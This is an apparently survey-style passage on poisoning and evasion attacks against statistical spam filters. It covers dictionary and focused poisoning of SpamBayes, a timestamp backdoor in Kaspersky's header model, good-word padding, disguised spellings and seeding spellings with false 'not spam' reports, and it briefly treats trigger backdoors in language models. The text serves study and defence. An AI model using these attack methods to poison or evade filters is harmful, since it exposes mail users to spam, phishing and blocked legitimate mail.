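Other filters that use the same algorithm may share the weakness. They include BogoFilter, SpamAssassin and the Thunderbird mail program, according to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on these attacks. Barreno accepts that the overall effect on SpamAssassin may be small, because the filter combines the learned score with other components.

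### Why rare words move furthest

The attack works mainly through words that appear in few training messages. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages and uses Robinson's starting values, s = 1 and x = 0.5. A word that has appeared in 2 spam and 20 ham messages has a raw score of 2 / 22, or 0.09, and a smoothed score of (0.5 + 2) / 23, or 0.11, which makes it good evidence of ham.

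The filter then trains on 101 attack messages that contain the word. The word is now in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, which is 2.02 percent, and still in 20 of 5,000 ham messages, which is 0.40 percent. Its raw score becomes 2.02 / (2.02 + 0.40), or 0.83. Smoothing hardly changes that, because the filter now has 123 messages to go on. The same calculation for other words gives very different results:

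| Messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 2 spam, 20 ham | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 10 spam, 200 ham | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 500 spam, 1,500 ham | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The most common word's score barely changes, because 101 more appearances in spam add little to the 500 it already had. The word that appeared in 200 ham messages becomes much weaker evidence of ham but still counts towards it. The score changes most for a word with no history, which SpamBayes used to ignore and now treats as almost certain proof of spam. Any unusual but legitimate word falls into this group if it is on the attacker's list and has not appeared in this inbox before.

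Real messages mix these kinds of words. Suppose a message has ten words that count toward its score, five like the word in the second row of the table and five like the word in the third. It scores practically 0 before the attack and 0.79 afterwards, which SpamBayes marks "unsure". If the message also contains one listed word that the filter had never seen before the attack, the score rises to 0.94 and the message goes to the spam folder.

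### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who wants to block one particular message can leave out most of the dictionary and send only words likely to appear in that message. Nelson and colleagues tested this focused attack using an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and 20 randomly chosen ham messages as targets. Their simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and sent 300 messages containing the guessed words.

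When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words, the filter changed its verdict on 60 percent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 percent of the time. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16 percent of the original training mail. Measured against an inbox of 5,000, they are 6 percent.)

An attacker can miss most of the words and still succeed, because a correct guess raises a word's score a lot, while a miss lowers it only slightly. In an inbox of this size, a word seen in 2 spam and 20 ham messages goes from 0.11 to 0.93 if all 300 attack messages contain it. If none of them do, its score falls only to 0.10, because the extra spam slightly reduces the share of spam in which it appears. Nelson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the score of every token in three of the target messages before and after the attack.

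The exact success rates are less certain than those of the dictionary attack. In the paper, an attacker who guessed half of the words and sent 100 attack messages caused 32 percent of the targets to be misclassified. In Barreno's thesis, from the same spring, the figure for the same number of messages and share of words is nearly 100 percent. The thesis also gives the inbox size as 5,000 in the text and 10,000 in the caption, and neither document explains the difference. In both documents, partial knowledge is enough for the attack to work, but it is unclear how many messages the attacker needs.

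The filter also has to train on the attack messages before the target message arrives. If it retrains weekly, the attack messages have to be in the training mail before the last update that precedes the target. A contractor who knows the deadline for bids could plan for this more easily than someone trying to block an unexpected message. In a follow-up, *Misleading Learners*, Nelson and colleagues (2009) added an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

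### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. They called the more successful one Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It tests what each new message would do to a small filter before letting the real filter train on it:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail to train on, and another 50 to serve as a test.
2. Train a filter on the 20 messages and count its errors on the 50.
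3. Add the new message to the 20, train again and count the errors again.
4. Repeat this with five different random draws and average the change.
5. If the new message causes a large enough increase in errors, leave it out of the training mail.

The tiny training set makes the test sensitive. With 10 spam and 10 ham messages, a word that has appeared in one ham message scores 0.25. After one dictionary message it scores 0.48, inside the band that SpamBayes ignores. A word that was not in the training mail rises from 0.50 to 0.75. One dictionary message shifts thousands of words this way, so the damage shows immediately.

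In the trial, each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff anywhere between those values caught every attack message and rejected none of the ordinary spam. The trial was small, comparing seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each, against 120 ordinary spam messages. It included no unusual ham, such as a long technical report, so it doesn't show how often the test would reject legitimate training mail.

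RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, and the 50 test messages may contain few of the words the attacker chose. Changing the cutoff cannot fix this, and the defender would need to know which future messages to protect and include similar ones in the test.

### Moving the thresholds

The other defence leaves the poisoned mail in the training set and is meant to compensate for its effect. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham but tends to raise the scores of spam too. If ham still scored lower than spam after the attack, the filter could separate the two again by moving its cutoffs.

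To find the new cutoffs, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the training mail and had it score the other half. For any possible cutoff t they then computed

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

Here g is the share of errors at cutoff t that are missed spam. It is near 0 when t is low and near 1 when t is high. They set the cutoff between ham and unsure where g was 0.05, and the one between unsure and spam where g was 0.95. A second version used 0.10 and 0.90, which narrowed the unsure range.

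The adjusted filter never sent ham to the spam folder at any attack strength, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up one percent of the mail. To find the legitimate mail marked as unsure, a user would have had to go through nearly all the spam by hand. The attack evidently changed the order of the scores as well as shifting them, because otherwise the new cutoffs would have separated most of the spam from the ham.

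Limiting the number of tokens that a filter trains on per message would be a simpler defense. Mason (2008) suggested it from the developers' side in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list about these results. Nobody in the exchange tested it, but a rough calculation suggests that it could help. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, an attacker would need 90 messages to cover the Usenet list once, and over 9,000 to give each word the same 101 appearances, which is nearly as many messages as the whole inbox contained. An attacker could use fewer messages by choosing the words most likely to do harm, and the limit would do little against a focused attack, whose messages are short anyway.

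### Adding common words to every spam message

A similar experiment four years before the attack on SpamBayes had much milder results. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) imagined that the biggest spammers all began adding ordinary English words to their messages. Users would report the messages as spam, and their filters would gradually learn to treat everyday language as suspicious.

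They tested this on Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 ham and 481 spam messages. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the evidence from individual words. They added 100 words to the body and two to the subject line of each spam message, in both the training and test sets. They drew the words at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words.

The main measure was precision, the share of messages labelled spam that really are spam, and it fell from 84.7 to 67.1 percent. A version of the filter that used only the most informative words did better, but its precision still fell from 94.5 to 84.5 percent. Both versions caught 99.6 percent of spam before the attack and all of it afterwards, because the added words made the spam easier to recognise.

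Precision depends on how much spam the test contains, so it is hard to compare with the 36 percent of ham that SpamBayes misclassified. By a rough conversion, the plain filter wrongly rejected about 3.6 percent of ham before the attack and 9.8 percent after it, while the version with selected words went from about 1.2 to 3.7 percent. These losses would annoy users, but they are far smaller than those in the SpamBayes experiment, even though Stern and colleagues poisoned every spam message in the collection, about a sixth of all the mail.

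The choice of words probably explains much of the gap. Stern and colleagues used 1,000 very common words, whose scores are hard to change because they also appear in a great deal of ham. These words made up 43 percent of word occurrences in the collection. All other words, including the names and technical terms that best identify a person's legitimate mail, kept their old scores. The Usenet list had 90 times as many words, and every attack message contained all of them. The two studies also used different filters and different mail, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

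Stern and colleagues thought that such an attack would be difficult in practice. A filter already trained on years of clean mail would change slowly, and only a newly installed one would learn the wrong scores from the start. The spammers would also have to cooperate, because any who stopped adding the words would get more mail delivered than the others and weaken the attack. Mason, who had worked on the 2004 report, wrote in the 2008 post that no spammers seemed to have used the method in the four years since.

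These objections carry less weight against a dictionary attack on one organisation. It needs no cooperation, because a single sender can supply all 101 messages, and those messages don't have to sell anything. But an ordinary spammer, who is selling to millions of people, gains little from ruining one organisation's filter, so the attack makes more sense for a commercial rival or someone with a grudge.

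Stern and colleagues also proposed a defence based on how easily a stranger could guess that a word belongs to a user's vocabulary. The filter would move the scores of easily guessed words towards 0.5 and leave the scores of personal ones alone. This would work well against a list of 1,000 common words but less well against a list of 90,000, which includes many fairly personal words without the attacker having to guess them. Family and project names might still be safe.

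### A flood of one-word spam

An attacker can also weaken a filter by diluting the spam it learns from. Graham-Cumming (2006) tried this in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* with messages that contained a single meaningless word. Many filters judge a word partly by the share of spam messages that contain it. If 100 of 1,000 spam messages contain "mortgage", the share is 10 percent. After another 99,000 spam messages without the word, the share falls to 0.1 percent, and "mortgage" looks much less typical of spam.

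The filter in this test was a naive Bayes program that trained on every message, using its own classification as the label. Graham-Cumming trained it on a public collection, then ran 10,075 personal emails through it, 6,658 of them ham and 3,417 spam. Without an attack, it caught 99.80 percent of the spam and misclassified 0.06 percent of the ham.

Graham-Cumming then mixed in the one-word messages. Each had a body of eight random letters, such as "HLAHEJGE", and the headers of a real spam message, so the filter always recognised it as spam and trained on it accordingly. Successive runs used 10, 20 and eventually 100 of these for every real spam message. At the highest level, 341,700 one-word messages got 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages delivered, which is over 3,000 one-word messages for each real one that got through. They also helped the user slightly, because the filter stopped misclassifying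 one of the few ham messages it had been getting wrong.

The one-word attack needed so many messages because it had to outnumber all the spam that the filter had learned from. Each message adds one useless entry and makes every other spam word very slightly less typical of spam, while a dictionary message adds to the counts of 90,000 words, most of them rare. The dictionary attack raises scores until ham looks like spam, whereas the flood of one-word messages lowers them until spam looks like ham.

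The flood was possible because the filter was set to train on its own verdicts, so no user had to report anything. Graham-Cumming pointed out that an operator could stop the attack by changing this setting or by regularly deleting words that have appeared only once or twice.

After reviewing this test and earlier ones, Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The article also notes that companies selling Bayesian filters tended to say that poisoning didn't work, while those selling other kinds of filters tended to say that it did. Graham-Cumming worked on POPFile, a Bayesian filter, but published the method and numbers so that anyone could check them.

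The dictionary attack came two years later and only partly fits that conclusion. Sending 101 messages is practical, although a check on message length or a test like RONI would probably stop them. The focused attack is harder to stop because its messages are few, short and look like ordinary spam.

### Poisoning a filter that reads only headers

The security company Kaspersky tested something close to a focused attack on part of its own mail filter. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on its research site Securelist, describes the experiments. The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that picks out suspicious messages and holds them while the company's experts and systems write new detection rules. The messages then go through a second scan.

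DeepQuarantine uses only technical headers, specifically their order, the name of the sender's mail program and the Message-Id, an identifier attached to each message when it is sent. Its training labels come automatically from the verdicts of the wider anti-spam system, which also examines the text. An attacker who wants a rival company's mail held back can therefore send messages with headers that imitate the rival's and bodies that contain blatant advertising or known phishing links. The wider system correctly labels these messages spam, and because DeepQuarantine doesn't use the body, it learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

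The researchers added such examples to stored training data in proportions from 0.1 to 10 percent. Once the examples made up more than about 5 percent, the model tended strongly to quarantine the company's real mail. In a training set of 100 million messages, that would be 5 million examples, which the researchers expected their monitoring to detect.

They then made the attack far more efficient by adding a backdoor, a marker that causes the wrong verdict only when it is present. Some mail programs write the date and time into the Message-Id. The poisoned examples carried the date on which the new model would go into service, so the model would quarantine the company's mail from that day. The attack required poisoning only 0.1 percent of the training data, or 100,000 of 100 million messages. When 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the model relied so heavily on the timestamp that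 it also quarantined more mail from other companies whose Message-Ids began with one.

The usual quality checks did not reveal any of this, because precision and recall (the share of spam that the filter catches) hardly changed at any level of poisoning. One reason is that the test data contained the same proportion of poisoned examples as the training data, also labeled "spam", so flagging them counted as correct. The victim's genuine mail was also too small a part of the total to affect the averages.

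Kaspersky's researchers therefore built a different check, which compared the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. To learn how much change was normal, they first measured the distances between models trained on clean data from different periods. The check detected the 5 percent attack and the backdoor set for the release date, but it missed a backdoor set for a year later because nothing in the current mail activated it.

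These experiments come closer to a working service than those on SpamBayes, because the model and its labeling process were real. But unlike an outsider, the researchers knew which headers the model used and inserted the poisoned examples directly into the training data. An outsider would have to send the examples to Kaspersky's customers and get them past the company's safeguards, such as limits on how much training data can come from a few sources. The harm was also milder than losing a message, because the quarantine releases mail that passes the second scan.

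### An optimised attack on a linear filter

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tested how much damage an attacker could do by calculating the poison precisely. One of their eight data sets was Spambase, which describes each of 4,601 emails with 57 numbers, such as how often certain words occur. The filter was a logistic classifier with a penalty on large weights, trained in one batch.

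The attacker in this study knows all the training data and may add a fixed number of examples. Half of these are labelled "ham" and half "spam". An optimisation program then adjusts their features so that the filter trained on the mixture does as badly as possible on the clean training data. The researchers measured the effect on separate test messages.

On Spambase, adding poisoned examples equal to 5 percent of the training set (69 examples for about 1,380 messages) reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points. At 10 percent and above, the average correlation between the filter's verdicts and the true labels was close to zero. At the 5 percent level, accuracy fell far less on most of the other data sets. On a set of breast cancer records, for example, it fell by only 1.4 points. Costa and colleagues suggest reasons for such differences but did not test them.

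These numbers don't carry over directly to email. The program could set each feature to any value between the lowest and the highest in the training data, independently of the others, but no real message can have the maximum frequency of every word at once. The attacker also got half of the poison labelled as ham, which the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could not do. The result shows how fragile a linear filter can be when someone controls its training examples directly, but a spammer who has to write actual emails would probably achieve less.

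### When the number of messages matters more than the share

Most of these experiments report the attacker's share of the training mail, which suggests that a larger service would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this can fail for large language models, which learn to generate text from huge collections of documents. In their tests, 250 poisoned documents made a model produce gibberish whenever it met a certain trigger phrase, and 100 were too few. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For that model, the poison made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. The setting differs from a dictionary attack because clean text contains almost nothing that contradicts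 what the model learns about an artificial trigger. The rough equivalent in SpamBayes is a word with no history, whose score rises to 0.995 after 101 attack messages whether the filter has trained on ten thousand other messages or ten million. A word already in use is harder to shift in a larger inbox. The score of the word seen in 2 spam and 20 ham messages went from 0.11 to 0.83, but if the inbox is ten times as large and the word's counts grow in proportion, the same 101 messages move it only from 0.09 to 0.38. Results on triggers therefore apply more to backdoors, like the one in Kaspersky's test, than to attempts to turn everyday words against a filter. In a related test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, so even a successful trigger may not last in a model that keeps learning.

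## Experiments that add innocent words to spam

In a good-word attack, a spammer leaves the sales pitch as it is and adds words that the filter counts as evidence of legitimate mail. This is probably the simplest way to reword spam, because a program can append the same list to every message. It works only if the spammer knows which words to add.

### Graham's argument that innocent words are private

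In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, published a few months after *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) argued that spammers could not know which words would get a message past a recipient's filter. Graham's filter judged a message by the fifteen words whose scores were furthest from 0.5. A neutral word like "onion" scores too close to 0.5 to displace a word like "viagra", so padding a message with neutral words achieves nothing. The spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own ham, such as friends' names and terms from work. Those differ from person to person, and Graham saw no way for a spammer to discover them.

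A spammer who did discover them would not need many. Under Graham's formula, a message scores 0.01 if seven of the fifteen words score 0.99 and the other eight score 0.01.

Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers had begun adding random dictionary words and passages from books and news articles. The filter still caught over 99.7 percent of spam. The pasted passages resembled neither spam nor Graham's own mail. The result comes from only one mailbox, which was unusual because much of Graham's mail was about spam.

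### Ten thousand messages to one mailbox

In 2004 Graham-Cumming tried two attacks on POPFile. Adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04 percent of the copies past the filter. The other attack added a web bug, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message. Whenever the image loaded, a second Bayesian program trained on the words in the delivered copy. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get spam through.

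The words that worked were an odd set. In *spam classification breaker*, an online discussion of the test, one participant guessed that "Berkshire" and "Marriott" worked because Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Graham was therefore right that the best words are personal, but wrong that spammers can't find them. Still, sending 10,000 test messages to each person is impractical for anyone selling to millions.

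There are easier ways to guess which words a victim's filter treats as innocent. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his own email address online, and found that about 40 percent were pure ham to the filter. Programs that harvest addresses from web pages could collect such words at the same time. Spammers could also reply to something the victim had posted on a public mailing list and quote the full post, a trick one participant had seen only rarely. That also takes more work than sending everyone the same text.

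### Common words against two filters

Later that year Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested words that are common in English generally. They trained the filters SpamBayes and CRM114 on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public collections. They then made 1,000 versions of one short advertisement for spyware removal for each number of added words.

CRM114 caught every version, and adding common words raised its spam scores. Wittel and Wu suspected that it recognised suspicious sequences of words. But the two filters differed in training as well as design, since CRM114 had trained only on the messages it misclassified and SpamBayes on every message.

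Adding 50 common words moved 984 of the 1,000 versions to "unsure" in SpamBayes and none to the inbox, though people often cite this result as showing that 50 words are enough to get past the filter. With 100 common words, 943 versions reached the inbox. Random dictionary words were less effective, and with 400 of them, 858 versions reached the inbox.

SpamBayes developers were surprised, because the filter ignores words with scores near 0.5. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, pointed out that the test message had only a sender and a subject line, while real mail has many more headers that help a filter. The ham and spam also came from different sources, and Wittel and Wu had removed spammy words from their list of common ones. Meyer then repeated the test, first with public collections and then with personal mail:

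| Test and training mail | 50 words added | 100 words added | 400 words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, public collections | 0 ham, 984 unsure | 943 ham, 57 unsure | 1,000 ham |
| Repeat, public collections | 319 ham, 674 unsure | 781 ham, 219 unsure | 975 ham, 25 unsure |
| Repeat, Meyer's own mail | 0 ham, 343 unsure | 0 ham, 495 unsure | 0 ham, 827 unsure |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the training mail, not the missing headers, because Meyer used the same bare message throughout. Meyer tried three ways of training on personal mail, and none of 21,000 padded messages reached the inbox. This is good evidence for Graham's argument, though it again comes from one person's mail, and the attack did push many messages into the unsure folder.

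### Words chosen to beat a shared filter

Graham's argument depends on everyone having a personal filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked filters that many people share. Hotmail volunteers had each labelled too little mail to train individual filters, so Lowd and Meek trained on all 500,000 messages together. One list of innocent words could then work against every user.

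Researchers tested a naive Bayes filter and a linear filter. To compare them, they rescaled the weights so that added words with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam message delivered. The most innocent word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13, so eight words that strong would be enough. The most innocent word in the linear filter had a weight of −0.63, so two would be enough. The linear filter missed 31 percent less spam when nobody was attacking it, but an attacker who knew its most innocent words could fool it more easily.

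An attacker without that knowledge has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, perhaps because spammers were already using them. The most common words in news, books, speech or Usenet postings helped, but the attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Lowd and Meek did much better with words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam, which an attacker can find by comparing public texts with a public spam archive.

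Attackers who can send test messages and see the verdicts can do better still:

1. Start with a legitimate message and change it towards a spam message one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The result is a message that is only just spam.
2. Add a dictionary word to this borderline message and send it. If the filter now delivers it, the word is a good one.
3. Repeat with other words until the list is long enough.

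A slower version also ranks the good words by testing which ones can outweigh various spammy words. The table shows how many words each method had to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes filter | Linear filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
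| Testing and ranking words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

These filters blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail, which no mail service would accept. Lowd and Meek attribute part of this rate to mistakes in the volunteers' labels. The high rate probably did not exaggerate the filters' vulnerability, because they were more vulnerable in a brief trial where they blocked 5 percent of legitimate mail.

### Feedback to the sender

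Without feedback from the filter, an attacker can't carry out the attacks in the two lower rows of the table. The result in the top row also becomes harder to achieve, because an attacker who never sees a verdict can't tell which word list to use. The list made by comparison with Reuters news articles needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the linear filter. The Usenet list was the best against the linear filter and the worst against naive Bayes.

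Graham-Cumming recommended simple countermeasures for a personal filter: blocking remote images and withholding the error messages and non-delivery reports that show a sender what happened to a message. Hiding the verdict is much harder for a shared service, where spammers can have their own accounts. Lowd and Meek point out that adding random errors to the filter's answers wouldn't help much, because the attacker can send each test several times and average the results.

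The size of the audience determines whether testing is worthwhile. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### One word repeated a thousand times

An attacker could fool some filters by repeating a single common word, without any feedback. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had correctly blocked and added 1,000 copies of the word "one". POPFile then classified the message as ham with near certainty.

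The attack worked because POPFile counted every repetition of a word as new evidence. "One" was almost neutral, with a ham probability of 0.536 and a spam probability of 0.464, so each copy multiplied the odds of ham by about 1.15. The odds that the original message was spam were about 5,800 to 1, so 61 copies would have been enough to cancel them. A thousand copies multiplied the odds of ham by about 10⁶². SpamBayes would have counted the word only once, if at all.

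The spammer doesn't need to know the victim's vocabulary. Guillion and Graham-Cumming examined the filters of several long-time users and found that between 50 and 80 percent of the 100 most common words that POPFile counted leaned towards ham. A word picked at random from that list would therefore work at least half the time.

Correcting the filter after padded spam gets through can make it block real email. When a user marks as spam a message that repeats a word 1,000 times, POPFile adds 1,000 to the word's spam count. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end" and reclassified them as spam. POPFile then blocked a real email that thanked the recipient and promised to look at something next week. The researchers had picked the three words to match that email, but a spammer sending hundreds of padded messages could hit on them by chance. Capping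 the number of times a word counts in one message would prevent both the missed spam and the blocked email.

### Retraining on padded spam

In Lowd and Meek's tests, by contrast, retraining worked very well. They split their 10,000 test messages in half. To each spam message in one half, they added words from a list of 1,000 until it got past the filter or they had added 100 words. They then retrained the filters on this half, with the padded spam correctly labelled, and tested them on the other half.

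Before retraining, adding words found by simple testing reduced the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 62.52 percent, and adding the ranked words reduced it by 87.22 percent. For the linear filter, the reductions were 99.76 and 99.94 percent, so it blocked almost none of the padded spam. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked of the original spam, and the largest remaining reduction was 0.15 percent.

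Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary. The filters received thousands of correct labels at once, whereas a real service has to wait for users to report the spam that got through. To give the new examples more weight, Lowd and Meek copied them up to 100 times and chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, which makes the outcome look somewhat better than it would in use. They reported only how much spam the filters blocked, so it is unclear whether the filters became more likely to block ham containing the 1,000 words, as happened with POPFile.

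The spam was also padded from the same list before and after retraining, so the attacker never responded to the retrained filter. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, had the same limitation in a test on 36,674 messages sorted by date. They trained each filter on one period and tested it on the next, with its threshold set so that nine in ten flagged messages were spam. A linear filter caught 98.6 percent of spam without an attack, but 56.7 percent when half of the spam contained 500 extra words. Training on spam with ten good words added raised the 56.7 percent figure by about a third. With 30 or more added, the good words began to indicate spam. Jorgensen and colleagues stress that this training works only if later spam uses the same good words.

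They proposed a filter that wouldn't depend on retraining. It sorts the words of a message into spammy, neutral and innocent groups, classifies each group separately, and blocks the message if any group looks like spam. In the same attack, its catch rate fell only from 96.3 to 92.7 percent. But when the attacker knew the training mail and the filter's vocabulary, and added every useful word, this filter also performed too badly to be practical.

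*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) doesn't let any word lower the spam score, so adding innocent words doesn't help spam get through. But innocent words also protect legitimate mail from being marked as spam. When Jorgensen and colleagues trained a linear filter on spammy words alone, the attack had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 72.3 percent of spam.

### Old mail and newer filters

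Researchers still test newer filters on old mail. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked six deep-learning filters using the SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007 collections. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, added innocent words and sentences to spam aimed at filters built on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. They found the words by attacking a simpler classifier, and the language models were also susceptible to them. But those models read only the first 32 tokens of each message, so a few sentences added at the top could push the sales pitch beyond that limit. A filter that reads the whole message might not fail this way.

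The old experiments still help explain why the attack works. Any filter that lets signs of ham offset signs of spam gives spammers a reason to add signs of ham, and spammers were still hiding filler text in their messages in 2026. The numbers of added words in the experiments are much less likely to apply to current filters, because they depend on the filter's weights and training mail, and large services don't judge a message by its wording alone. The speed of recovery is also unknown, because none of these experiments let the attacker look for new words after the filter had retrained.

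## Experiments with leetspeak and other disguised spelling

While a good-word attack adds evidence of ham to a spam message, disguised spelling removes evidence of spam by replacing a word that appears in the filter's training data with a token that doesn't. SpamBayes, for example, has no counts for "m0rtgage" and ignores it.

The filter's weak point is its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, traced nearly every recent attack to it. Word scores differ between mailboxes, but every copy of a filter program cuts text by the same fixed rules, so a spammer can work out those rules by trial and error and use them against everyone who runs the program.

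The table applies five kinds of disguise to one word and shows what the SpamBayes rules described earlier would make of each.

| Disguise | Example | Result in SpamBayes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution (leetspeak) | m0rtg@ge | A new token |
| Insertion | m_o_r_t_g-a-g-e | A token that records only the "m" and the length, because the string has more than twelve characters |
| Splitting | m o r t g a g e | Nothing, because every piece has fewer than three characters |
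| Misspelling | morgtage | A new token |
| Look-alike letter | "mortgage" with a Cyrillic "a" | A new token that looks the same as the old one on screen |

Spammers can also split a word with HTML tags that the reader doesn't see, for example between "Bit" and "coin". A filter that deletes the tags before dividing the text into words recovers the whole word, but one that replaces them with spaces gets two harmless pieces. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, found words split by tags in 16 of 386 phishing emails from 2024, and look-alike letters in only one.

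The insertion example comes from *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* (Sharma and Lewis, 2006), which describes the ways of disguising a word as endless. That is only a slight exaggeration. "Mortgage" has seven gaps between its letters, and if each gap can hold any of ten punctuation marks or nothing, there are 11⁷ spellings, or about 19 million. SpamBayes would replace 98 percent of them with a handful of shared tokens because they are too long, but it would still store the other 387,000 or so separately. The shared tokens are also poor evidence of spam, since they cover ordinary words such as "manufacturing".

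### How quickly a filter learns a new spelling

A single disguise doesn't last long once people report it. Suppose a filter uses Robinson's starting values, s = 1 and x = 0.5, and has trained on equal numbers of spam and ham messages. After k messages labelled "spam" and none labelled "ham", a new spelling scores

f = (0.5 + k) / (1 + k)

This gives a score of 0.75 after one reported message, 0.875 after three and 0.95 after nine. The plain word may never score that high, because banks and friends use it too. If "mortgage" has appeared in 100 spam and 20 ham messages, it scores 0.83, so "m0rtgage" is stronger evidence of spam after only three reports. Zdziarski gives a real example from a trained filter, where the token "s0r+C|ubs" had appeared in 12 spam messages and no ham and scored 0.99.

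The effect on a whole message takes a little longer. Suppose a spam message has four telltale words that score 0.95 each and two ordinary words that score 0.2 each. The ordinary words are common enough that a few more labels hardly change their scores. The spammer disguises the four telltale words, and users report the message each time it arrives:

| Spelling of the four words | Score of each word | Score of the message | Verdict |
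|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.93 | Spam |
| Disguised, no reports | 0.50 (ignored) | 0.12 | Ham |
| Disguised, 1 report | 0.75 | 0.64 | Unsure |
| Disguised, 3 reports | 0.875 | 0.85 | Unsure |
| Disguised, 6 reports | 0.93 | 0.91 | Spam |
| Disguised, 9 reports | 0.95 | 0.93 | Spam |

One report keeps the message out of the inbox, and after nine reports the disguise has no effect. The spammer therefore has to keep changing the spelling.

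### The delay before each update

Sharma and Lewis, who worked for the email security company Proofpoint, describe a "spam counter lag", meaning that the filter can add a disguised word to its vocabulary only after the word has appeared in spam. How much this lag helps the spammer depends on who shares the filter and when it updates.

In a shared filter that learns from every report, a new spelling can gain the spammer little. If one recipient in a hundred reports the message, six reports arrive after about 600 deliveries. A campaign of a million messages would then need around 1,700 sets of new spellings, which a program can easily produce. With weekly retraining, a new spelling can last all week. With personal filters, each user has to train their own, so a spammer who never sends the same person the same spelling twice is always using spellings that person's filter hasn't learned.

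If a spammer changes the spelling but keeps the same web address, headers or surrounding phrases, each spam report strengthens the filter's association between those features and spam. Unless the spammer varies them too, the filter will catch the message without relying on the disguised words.

A filter can also avoid some of the delay by treating disguise as a sign of spam. Sharma and Lewis trained a separate classifier to recognise disguised words without working out the originals. It reached about 96 percent accuracy when they limited it to words that spammers often disguise. Adding it to Proofpoint's filter improved overall effectiveness by an average of 0.2 percent. The gain is useful at tens of millions of messages a day, but its small size suggests that the rest of the filter was already catching most disguised spam.

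### Labelling the disguise as ham first

An attacker who can submit false reports could make the delay much longer. Before the real campaign begins, the attacker invents a spelling, sends messages containing it to accounts they control, and reports those messages as "not spam". There are no honest labels yet to offset the false ones.

With h false ham labels and k honest spam labels, the score becomes

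f = (0.5 + k) / (1 + h + k)

Three false reports take the new spelling from 0.5 to 0.125, which makes it good evidence of ham. Three honest reports then bring it back to 0.5, and the fourth raises it to 0.56, still inside the band that SpamBayes ignores. The larger effect comes later:

| Score of the new spelling | Spam labels needed with no false reports | Spam labels needed after three false reports |
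|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Above 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.875 | 3 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 66 |

The false labels stay in the counts, so the filter needs many more correct ones before the raw score gets close to 1. In the previous example, four spellings prepared in this way would lower the message's score from 0.12 to 0.01. An attacker could also add such tokens to undisguised spam. Graham argued that spammers couldn't discover which words a filter treats as innocent, but they could create such words with a few false reports to a shared filter.

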